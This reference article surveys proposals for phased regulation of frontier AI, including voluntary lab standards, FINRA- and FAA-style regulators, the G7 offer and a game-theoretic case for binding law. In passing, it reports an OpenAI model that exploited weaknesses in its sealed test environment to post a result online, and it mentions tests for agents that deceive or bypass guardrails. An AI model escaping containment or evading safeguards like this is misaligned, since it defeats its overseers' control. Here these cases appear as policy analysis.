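# Phased international regulation of AI: from voluntary practice at leading labs to rules for widely available models

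## What phased regulation means and where the idea came from

Phased international regulation of AI is a proposal to govern advanced artificial intelligence in three stages, starting with the companies that build the most capable systems and ending with rules for everyone who can build or run them. In stage one, leading labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agree on good practice and follow it voluntarily. In stage two, national law makes that practice binding. In stage three, an international regime extends it to all developers of highly capable models. The stage labels are this reference's own. People who have proposed phased regulation draw the boundaries between stages in different places, and some would start two stages at once.

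Stages one and two already have examples. In July 2023 seven AI companies agreed on voluntary safeguards with the Biden administration, and in May 2024 sixteen companies, from Amazon to China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) surveys several such pledges, including the Seoul commitments. The European Union's AI Act belongs to stage two because it binds companies and carries fines. Stage three does not yet exist. The stages can overlap. In the Paris call for AI safety and security of November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies signed the same voluntary pledge. The United States and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

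### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers train one on text and other data using a vast amount of calculation, called compute, which is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model or retrain it to behave differently. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can later tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. If it instead releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, it can no longer do either.

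Proliferation is the spread of a capability from a few developers to many holders. The most obvious route is open release. Others are theft, leaks, independent development and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a leak and a case of distillation, both from early 2023. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, but within a week users had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 training LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Later research suggested that models trained this way do not match the larger model's abilities.

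The remaining terms concern rules. A standard is an agreed description of what a developer should do, for instance which dangerous abilities to test for. Companies can follow one by choice, and a legislature can make it compulsory. In pre-release testing, someone other than the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before it becomes available. A capability threshold is a defined level of ability or risk at which a particular safeguard or rule begins to apply. Licensing forbids an activity unless an authority has approved it in advance. Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is complying, and it matters most in stage three, where the parties may be rival states.

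### The blueprint of 2023

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever outlined a staged path to regulation in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They expected that future systems far beyond human ability would need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what such an agency might require, and individual countries could then put those parts into law. Models below a significant capability threshold would stay outside the scheme. The statement is short and gives little detail on how this would work.

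Anderljung and colleagues supplied much of the detail in a paper later that year. Its twenty-four authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes, and not all of them necessarily endorsed every claim. They define a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Some of them would have preferred a definition based on whether development pushes past existing capabilities, rather than on danger.

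The choice between defining the regulated models by rank and defining them by danger matters for phasing. A rule based on rank covers the leading labs' newest models and stops covering a model once rivals overtake it, even though the model is as dangerous as before (unless society's defences have improved). A rule based on danger continues to cover that model, and it covers more developers as the ability to build one spreads. Stage one can use the definition by rank, but stage three needs the definition by danger.

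The paper suggested training compute as a rough first test of which models to regulate, with 10^26 FLOP as an example threshold that perhaps no model had reached at the time. A regulator can apply such a threshold before training starts, and anyone who can afford that much compute can probably afford to comply. But better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute, so the models that can be trained below the threshold become more dangerous each year. Someone could also take an open-weight model just below the threshold and train it further until it crosses. The paper tentatively proposed lowering the threshold over time and setting minimal rules on open release for models trained with 10 to 100 times less compute than the threshold.

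The case for regulating these models at all rests on three problems, each of which defeats some simpler kind of rule:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** Overall performance improves fairly smoothly with scale, but particular skills have sometimes appeared abruptly (how often is disputed), and users keep finding new ones after release. Rules that cover only known high-risk uses, such as policing, will miss some of the danger.
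- **Safety after deployment.** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and users find ways round the refusals. Often the same ability serves both good and bad ends, and the developer cannot see which.
- **Proliferation.** In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, while running one cost far less. Many more people could therefore misuse a model than could build one.

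Proliferation is the most serious problem for a purely corrective approach because it makes the other errors permanent. If a lab discovers a dangerous ability after release, it can switch the model off on its own servers but not on other people's.

In response, the authors proposed three building blocks: a process for writing safety standards and revising them quickly; visibility for regulators, through disclosure duties, audits and whistleblower protection; and a means of securing compliance. The paper comes closest to describing a sequence in the third. Self-regulation and voluntary certification are "an important first step", partly because they build up the pool of testers and auditors that any later regime will need, but the authors did not expect them to be enough. A supervisory authority could go further by naming offenders, fining them or shutting them out of the market. Licensing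 goes further still, because it applies before harm occurs. A government might require a licence for wide deployment, as it does with medicines, and perhaps for development too, because thieves can take a model before its release and labs use new models internally. The authors reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and thought it might overburden developers in 2023.

The order is fairly loose. Governments could combine the measures, and could start on standards and visibility immediately. The paper warns that acting too early might lock in bad rules, but also that uncertainty "should not impede immediate action". People who want to start with voluntary practice and people who want laws now can therefore both find support in it.

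The paper says little about its international stage. One sentence of the conclusion describes allies and partners building a regime together "over time", and a footnote lists forms it could take: an international standards body, trade agreements that favour compliant AI products, or subsidised access for poorer countries in return for help against proliferation. The paper leaves open who would lead and what an agreement would contain. It also acknowledges that the scheme relies partly on capable models remaining expensive to build. If millions of actors could build them instead of a handful, more effort might have to go into regulating use and protecting against harm. Stage three has to deal with that situation, but the paper does not propose a design for it.

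Later proposals describe the final stages in more detail. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts with national rules tied to compute, moves on to risk assessments and security requirements, and ends with audits of data centres. It also proposes an international agency that would first run evaluations and only later monitor compliance.

### Safe systems at one lab, dangerous systems at another

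Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, came at the matter from a different worry, that advanced AI might pursue aims its makers never intended. Karnofsky (2023), in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, separates two tasks. The "initial alignment problem" is to build the first very powerful systems, roughly at human level, so that they are safe. The "deployment problem" is to reduce the risk that someone, somewhere, deploys dangerous systems even though the technology to make safe ones exists. (Karnofsky discloses that his wife is president of Anthropic and owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

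A pact among a few labs can address the alignment problem, because the people who must do the work are parties to it. It does much less for the deployment problem. Even if every leading lab tests thoroughly and makes its own models safe, a company outside the pact can still train a comparable model without the precautions. Someone who steals or downloads the weights of a well-behaved model may also be able to train the good behaviour out of it. Karnofsky hopes that cautious developers, perhaps with help from safe AI, will come to outnumber incautious ones and be able to slow or stop them. That requires some way to constrain people who never joined the pact.

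Karnofsky's account of "standards and monitoring" covers all three stages. In his scenario, several top labs first sign an imperfect voluntary standard. It might say, for example, that if a model seems able to copy itself and survive on its own, the lab may not deploy it or scale up significantly without strong assurances of security and alignment. Companies that don't sign then start to look odd and lose talent and customers. Evaluators and auditors begin to specialize in the standard, and when a government decides to regulate, it hires them and copies their framework. In the last step, which departs from Anderljung and colleagues, the United States, perhaps with other governments, enforces the standard abroad unilaterally, by means ranging from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare. Karnofsky thinks people who call international standards hopeless because treaties are hard have overlooked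 this option.

In the earlier *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, Karnofsky (2022) describes a hypothetical international agency that tracks the most advanced AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. It could be a private nonprofit that monitors companies with their permission, or a treaty body with legal powers. In either form, its influence would come mainly from governments usually taking its advice. Stage three therefore need not mean a treaty, and a body that begins in stage one could grow into the stage-three role.

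Karnofsky concedes that voluntary standards may be easy to game and may slow careful companies while careless ones overtake them. A comment from the researcher Carl Shulman, which he prints in a footnote, puts a rough number on how long a partial regime holds. Shulman supposes that effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows fourfold or more each year. A developer outside the rules with a sixteenth of the leaders' resources then reaches the same level of danger in one to two years. In general, if the outsider starts with 1/*R* of the leaders' effective compute and grows by a factor *g* each year, it reaches their starting point after

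$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

years. With *g* = 4 and *R* = 16 that is two years. Cut the outsider's share by a further factor of sixteen, to 1/256, and the delay is still only four. Restricting the outsider's starting resources therefore buys time slowly; restricting its growth would buy much more, and a pact confined to the leading labs has no means of doing that. The sum also flatters the pact, because it assumes that the outsider has to build its own model. An outsider with stolen or openly released weights need not wait at all.

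Stage one can still be useful. Shulman thought that even three, six or twelve extra months might be enough for important safety work, and Karnofsky's sequence needs the early volunteers to create something for governments to copy. But a regime for a few labs leaves most of the deployment problem unsolved, which matters more the sooner others catch up.

### Four positions

By late 2026 the proposals under discussion differed mainly over which stage should come first. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wants a US-led body to vet frontier models before release, Constantin reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). It would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that US brokers fund and that polices them under government supervision. Hassabis has also called for international standards, according to The National's *King Charles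 leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on 30 November, citing the competitive disadvantage of having paused work on its most capable models in September, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. It wants the European Union and the United States to enforce existing law now, under threat of prison terms or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. The leaders of Finland and Norway want the international step to come early. Their September appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks companies for mandatory pre-release testing and asks UN members to explore an institution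 that could set standards and enable verification. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that more than twenty leaders have endorsed the nonbinding appeal, but not those of the United States or China.

The remaining camp wants no international regulator. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) takes a milder view, rejecting a single global body but expecting several overlapping institutions.

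| Position | Who holds it | What comes first | What comes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading labs first | Hassabis; OpenAI | Shared standards and testing at the leading labs | International rules for all developers of highly capable models |
| Binding national law now | AlgorithmWatch | Enforcement of existing law against companies and their executives | A global agreement, if one ever comes |
| International body or treaty now | The leaders of Finland and Norway, with their co-signatories | Talks on an international institution, alongside mandatory testing | Agreed thresholds and working verification |
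| No international regulator | Opponents of any global authority; in milder form, Carnegie Endowment | National rules and non-binding norms | No central regulator; for Carnegie, overlapping institutions and some binding law |

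## The case for starting with the leading labs

The argument for starting with the leading labs is mostly practical. A few companies build the frontier models and employ many of the people able to test them, and no test is yet reliable enough to write into law. Voluntary work could begin within months and might produce the tests that a later law would need.

The companies are few enough to fit round one table. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, estimates that a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI would have perhaps a dozen members. FINRA has more than 3,000. Nearly all the major labs already belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI helped to found, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. (Thomas names Elon Musk's xAI as the one exception.)

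The expertise is in the same few places. Thomas points out that the details a regulator would need about training data, training methods and safety results are either trade secrets or things that insiders know from practice. Government pay scales and hiring rules make those insiders hard to recruit. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy reach a similar view in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) on 23 July 2026. They write that, after access to the models themselves, the scarcest resource is people who can test them in a scientifically valid way. Vinh Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

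The best reason to start with voluntary testing is probably that the tests are still unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues see no settled science of assessing frontier models. Benchmarks saturate, meaning the best models all score near the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes them. Testers don't report the uncertainty in their results. A certificate may not hold after the developer updates the system. If a legislature made release depend on these tests, it would probably block some safe models and allow some dangerous ones, and it would be slow to correct the mistake. In a voluntary trial, testers can make mistakes while less depends on the results.

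This is a reason to delay the pass mark, but not the duty to be tested. A government could require labs to submit their models for testing now and decide later what counts as passing. Anderljung and colleagues thought in 2023 that governments could start on disclosure and audits immediately. A voluntary start would be faster, and how much that matters depends on how long a law would take.

In 2026, binding AI rules looked a long way off in the United States. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government early access to models with advanced cyber abilities. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House had cancelled the signing of a nearly identical draft in late May, after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it. The signed order rules out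 any mandatory licence or permit. Earlier drafts had asked for access 90 days before release. The final text asks for "up to" 30, which Sacks called "a game changer" because labs could comply without delaying their models, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. An analysis in Lawfare of the cancelled draft concluded that voluntary measures were the most this administration would support, not a starting point. If that is right, a voluntary scheme was the only kind available, and nobody in the administration was planning the second stage.

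Another argument for starting with the leading labs is competition. If one lab tests its models for longer than its competitors do, it releases them later and loses customers. Thomas cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models because competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI, which cut its testing time. A standard that all the leading labs adopt together removes this disadvantage, as long as they all keep to it.

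### Hassabis's framework

The most developed version of the labs-first proposal is Demis Hassabis's essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026. Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, within a few years. He argues that commercial and geopolitical competition is pushing the technology ahead of anyone's understanding of it. He wants the United States to set up a standards body, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. The body would need substantial funding to pay for first-rate staff and enough compute for large-scale testing. He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that independent members should form a majority of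 the board and that he hoped the body would be at work before the end of the year.

The body would choose benchmarks and set thresholds on them. A model that meets the thresholds would be "Frontier-class", and an organisation that has one would be a "Frontier Lab". The body would update the benchmarks regularly as capabilities grow, but Hassabis does not say whether an update could raise the bar. If it could, older models would drop out of the scheme, and his definition of a frontier model would depend on how it compares with other models rather than how dangerous it is. Otherwise, more labs would qualify over time, and the group would grow beyond a dozen.

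The body would encourage frontier labs to publish model cards (documents giving a model's technical details), keep strong internal cybersecurity, vet key staff and put enough resources into safety and security research. Hassabis told Axios that labs would want the frontier label because it would be a "prestige kind of asset".

Hassabis proposes that frontier labs at first share models with the body voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". This wording, which matches the June executive order, sets a maximum, so a lab that handed over its model two days before launch would comply. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stricter rule.

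The reviewers would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, working with federal agencies and the US national laboratories where national security is involved. In agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves), they would look for signs of deception and attempts to bypass safety guardrails. They would also check that a model watermarks the images it generates and reasons in text that people can read. The tests would change perhaps every quarter. Labs would help write them at first, but the body should eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that developers cannot train their models just to pass them.

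The review happens 30 days before release, so it could miss a model that a lab uses only internally, and it would come too late to prevent incidents during earlier testing. Kahn reports one such incident at OpenAI. An unreleased model had instructions to post a result to GitHub, a public site for sharing code, but OpenAI was running it in an environment sealed off from the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in that environment and then posted the result.

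Hassabis writes that once the assessment protocol "is shown to be effective and robust", "formalisation could quickly follow", and frontier models would then have to pass the assessment before deployment in the US market. Labs would also work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities discovered after release. The transition from stage one to stage two is the least developed part of the essay. Hassabis doesn't give a date or say how robustness would be measured and who would judge it. The labs would help write the early tests, and they would also have a commercial interest in how soon those tests are declared good enough to become mandatory.

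The framework could apply to frontier-class models from any country, open or closed. While it is voluntary, it would cover only models whose developers choose to take part. Once passing the review is compulsory, foreign companies would have a reason to submit their models, because they would need a pass to reach American customers. Developers of open-weight models would need to have them reviewed before publishing the weights.

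Models below the threshold, for instance from start-ups or universities, would be exempt. This addresses the concern that compliance costs would fall on small developers, but the scheme would not cover a dangerous model below the threshold.

If the situation became serious enough, the body could tighten the scheme, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". This is the most ambitious power in the essay, and it may be the hardest to use without legislation, because competitors who agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law. Thomas notes that FINRA can coordinate rival firms safely only because Congress wrote its structure into law.

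Hassabis calls the American body "a strong starting point" for shared international standards. He hopes it would lead other countries towards a consensus on the most serious risks while everyone gets access to the benefits, but he proposes no institution or timetable. He told Axios that within 18 months today's cyber capabilities, and much worse biological and nuclear ones, could exist in open-source models beyond any government's control. On that estimate, a voluntary trial, a US mandate and an international agreement would all have to happen within 18 months to prevent this.

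### What FINRA has that an AI body would lack

Hassabis takes as his model FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial-markets regulator, has governed markets through such organisations since 1934. FINRA is a private body, but every brokerage firm and registered representative must belong to it to trade securities. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

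FINRA writes detailed rules on matters such as customer protection, record-keeping and fraud, and the SEC can approve, reject or reverse them. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to undo it. A full rewrite first needs public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. Thomas thinks this two-speed procedure would suit AI, where tests go out of date faster than Congress can amend a law. FINRA also inspects and investigates its member firms, and can fine them, order them to repay customers, suspend them or ban them permanently. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court.

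Thomas describes the Frontier Model Forum as an early version of such a body, without statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. The right-hand column below lists the implications for any AI body that began without a statute.

| Feature | FINRA | An AI body without a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for anyone who trades securities as a broker | Optional; a lab can refuse to join, or leave |
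| Funding | Fees that members must pay | Contributions that labs can withdraw |
| Rules | Binding once the SEC approves them or lets them stand | Binding only as far as members agree by contract |
| Sanctions | Fines, repayment, suspension, permanent bans | Bad publicity, expulsion, whatever a contract allows |
| Oversight and appeal | SEC, then the federal courts | Whatever the body and the government arrange |
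| Coordination among rivals | Protected from antitrust liability | Exposed to it |

A government could not fill all of these gaps just by naming a private body as the regulator. Thomas explains that the US constitutional doctrine on delegating power to private parties requires a public agency to have the final say over the body's rules and penalties. According to Kahn, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them.

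Thomas would therefore begin with a statute from Congress. It would create a new supervising agency and require every company above certain levels of compute, revenue or research spending to join a self-regulatory organisation. The agency would then recognise the Frontier Model Forum as that organisation. In his example, a lab's new model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, and the rules require further safety tests before release. If the lab releases the model without completing them, the Forum can suspend the lab and impose fines with the force of federal law. If the Forum does nothing, the agency can sue.

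Hassabis and Thomas both cite FINRA, but they put the steps in opposite orders. Hassabis would start with a voluntary trial and make it compulsory if it works. Thomas argues that the model works only if it is compulsory, because a lab that invests in safety is protected only if its rivals have to do the same. FINRA's history supports Thomas on the narrow question of where its authority comes from. It is less informative about Hassabis's order, because the state of AI testing in 2026 has no close parallel in the rules for brokers.

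### The offer at Évian and Altman's forum

The companies had made an international offer a month before the essay. On 17 June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, had lunch with AI executives at their summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. Five days earlier, Anthropic had taken its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. America's allies therefore worried both that the models might be dangerous and that the US government might cut off access to them overnight.

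Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) quotes Hassabis asking for "a U.S.-led standards body", which would work closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted countries to cooperate on safe access to advanced models and on chip-trade rules that exclude China, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition*, which relays a CNBC report based on unnamed sources. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports a speech in which Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing" and impartially analyze capabilities and risks. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* quotes Altman telling the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like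 mine".

The response was friendly, but the lunch produced no binding outcome, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. An OpenAI official told reporters that Carney compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created after the 2008 financial crisis and which Carney once chaired (Semafor, *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*). In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give selected foreign countries or companies access to advanced US models.

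Altman developed his idea in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. His central proposal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), was a forum that would set standards, analyse risks and offer the technology to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". *Global rules for artificial intelligence* reports that he modelled it on international aviation standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the forum would certify both countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to secure compliance.

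This plan differs from Hassabis's, although both would have the United States lead. Hassabis would start with tests at home and hopes that other countries will adopt them, while Altman would start abroad by offering other countries access to American models in return for following the rules. That offer was attractive after the shutdown in June, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters at Évian that he hoped the standards would be a path to continued access. But access matters most to countries that cannot get a comparable model elsewhere. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which rivals more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). As such models get closer to the American ones, governments give up less by not following the rules.

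Brookings, the Washington think tank (which lists Google and Meta among its donors), advised the G7 to accept the companies' offer but change it. Companies want one set of rules across countries because a single market suits them. Governments could agree to that and ask for more, including standards on competition and audits of how companies behave. Civil society should take part, and the standards must be enforceable. Brookings cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Its standards have force because financial markets shun the countries on its blacklist. The Basel III capital rules for banks have force because national banking regulators apply them. In both cases an international group wrote the standard and others with financial power enforced it. The companies' offer at Évian did not include such enforcement.

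### The White House plan

The idea of a FINRA for AI soon had support inside the US government. Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had helped write a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg's sources said the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies frustrated by inconsistent treatment. Officials had shut foreigners out of Anthropic's models and persuaded OpenAI to make significant changes before releasing its latest model, Sol. Both companies thought the interventions were excessive.

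The essay also had rare support across the industry. Kahn reports that Altman called it "thoughtful", Musk thought it a good starting point, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Even Sacks saw merit in the idea and preferred it to direct government regulation. This is some evidence that a labs-first plan can win over people who would fight a licensing law. It is weaker evidence that they would accept the mandatory stage, because a company can praise a voluntary scheme without giving anything up.

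Bloomberg could not establish what tests the administration had in mind, who would pay for them or what the SEC would do. The SEC's role is puzzling because OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held at the time, though Kahn's point about the agency's unusual statutory powers may explain the choice.

The plan got as far as a draft executive order before stalling. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports, citing two people who had seen a draft, that the administration circulated an order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models. Even a signed order would have left most of the table above unchanged. A president can tell federal agencies to cooperate with a new body, but compulsory membership and fines with the force of law would need Congress, at least on Thomas's account of what makes FINRA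 work.

### Capture and missing authority

The standard objection to any self-regulatory body is capture, the tendency of a regulator to serve the industry it regulates. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are so low that some large firms would rather pay one every few years than spend what compliance requires. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved the label.

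An AI body might be easier to capture than FINRA, because each of its dozen members would be far more powerful than a typical broker. Thomas admits this but thinks the small membership also helps, because the public and a supervising agency can watch twelve companies much more closely than three thousand. He also doubts that the incumbents could use the rules to keep newcomers out, since anyone who can spend billions on compute can afford to comply. That argument works for a rival at the frontier, but Axios points to start-ups and open-source developers, who have no lawyers or government-relations staff to take them through certification. Hassabis's exemption would protect each of them until it built a model good enough to fall under the rules.

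Nguyen and colleagues take capture seriously and still want to go ahead. They compare labs that pay their own evaluators with the banks that paid for their own credit ratings before 2008. FINRA's answer is to have more public governors than industry ones, but they report concern that the public members' own interests shift over time, and with them the board's priorities. So they would divide the work, and the money, into three:

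- **Defining "safe" and "tested".** Only neutral money from outside the industry should pay for this.
- **Building shared testing tools.** AI companies can fund this part, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that runs AI benchmarks.
- **Evaluating the models.** Institutions with a record of public-interest work should do this. Their example pairs the RAND Corporation, for its experience with classified research, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, for its knowledge of civil and political rights.

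This is a better safeguard than Hassabis's independent majority, because a lab that pays for testing tools has no say over what counts as passing. It is also harder to set up. Nguyen and colleagues don't say who would provide the neutral funding, and Hassabis looked to industry for funding partly because the work is expensive.

They also disagree with Hassabis about what a test result can support. He wants a model to pass testing before it enters the US market. They would "sequence honestly" by certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one model on one day. They would also say openly that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. If they are right about the science, Hassabis's condition for the mandatory stage may take a long time to meet. A law could require those processes first, without waiting for a reliable pass mark.

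The body's position creates two further risks. It would have early access to every leading lab's models, which would make it one of the most valuable espionage targets in the world, and some of its findings would be national security secrets. Nguyen and colleagues want classification rules in place before the first such finding, with public ratings, confidential reports to labs and classified details kept separate. Allies may also refuse to accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. The proposed remedy is to reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start, which would move a small part of stage three into stage one.

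None of this supplies authority over the labs. Nguyen and colleagues come closest with their proposal to "bind funding to access", under which each lab would sign a multi-year agreement to provide money and models, including unreleased internal systems. Labs currently grant access one release at a time and can withdraw it. A contract would stop a lab from quietly leaving when a test went badly, and it would cover the internal models that Hassabis's plan leaves out. But it would bind only the labs that sign, and the lab with the most to hide has the strongest reason to refuse. Amodei wants a federal agency with the power to block releases from the first day. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Kahn, sees the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but insists on "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory, with independent audits. Hassabis could meet that demand and keep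 his order of steps by setting a date for the switch and naming someone other than the labs to decide whether the tests are ready.

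## The case for binding national law now

Competition gives labs a reason to want a shared voluntary standard, but supporters of immediate binding law expect competition to break that standard too. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). If he is right, governments should keep the voluntary first stage short or skip it.

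### Why the careful lab loses

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning. Two labs each choose to be either careful or fast. A careful lab tests its model fully and holds it back if it fails. Each cell gives lab A's payoff first and lab B's second.

| | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Lab A fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If lab B is careful, lab A gets 3 from being careful and 4 from being fast. If B is fast, A gets 1 from being careful and 2 from being fast. A gets 1 more by being fast whatever B does (in game theory, being fast "dominates"). The same is true for B, so both labs go fast and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. Neither lab has to be reckless for this to happen. A promise to be careful doesn't change these numbers, so each lab still gains by breaking it.

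A fine does change the numbers. Suppose a regulator fines fast labs an amount *F* and catches them with probability *q*. Being fast then costs *qF* on average, and its payoffs fall to 4 − *qF* against a careful rival and 2 − *qF* against a fast one. Careful becomes the better choice when 3 > 4 − *qF* in the first case and 1 > 2 − *qF* in the second. Both conditions reduce to

$$qF > 1$$

If the chance of catching a violation, *q*, is 0.25, the fine must exceed 4, which is all that a lab earns when it alone moves fast. If better inspection raised *q* to 0.8, any fine above 1.25 would be enough. A law with heavy penalties but few inspectors may therefore change very little.

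The game leaves out a lot, some of which favours the voluntary side. Real labs face the same choice again with every new model. Suppose each lab expects the other to respond to one fast release by releasing fast from then on. A lab that stops being careful then gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so staying careful is rational as long as the lab values each round at least half as much as the one before. But this works only if the labs can see what their rivals did, and much of the testing happens in private.

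A careful lab can also benefit from a better reputation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He still asks for a law, though he has every reason to think well of his own company's influence. Liability can also discourage a lab from moving too fast, because it may have to pay damages in court. If reputation is worth *r* to a careful lab and a fast lab expects to pay *L* in damages, careful dominates when *r* + *L* + *qF* > 1. With *r* + *L* at 0.5, the fine needed at *q* = 0.25 falls from 4 to 2. If *r* + *L* were more than 1, no fine would be necessary. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI labs.

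The table also counts only the labs' payoffs, and including harm to everyone else would strengthen the case for law. It also leaves out foreign labs that the regulator cannot fine, which would continue to move fast.

### Amodei's agency

Amodei came to this position fairly recently. In 2023 and 2024, he thought early legislation would probably create pointless requirements and miss the worst risks, according to his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic backed disclosure laws instead. He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to the company's summary of its proposals, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*. These findings are strong evidence about cyberattacks, but Amodei's claims about biological weapons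 and loss of control are still forecasts.

He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified third parties would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. If the results pointed to unacceptable risk, the government could "block or deter" the model's deployment, or reverse it. This power would cover only the four risks, with protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to secure their weights and report serious incidents promptly.

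The comparison with the FAA is loose, because Amodei would allow testing by either officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He does insist on the power to stop a release. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, would have no such power, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

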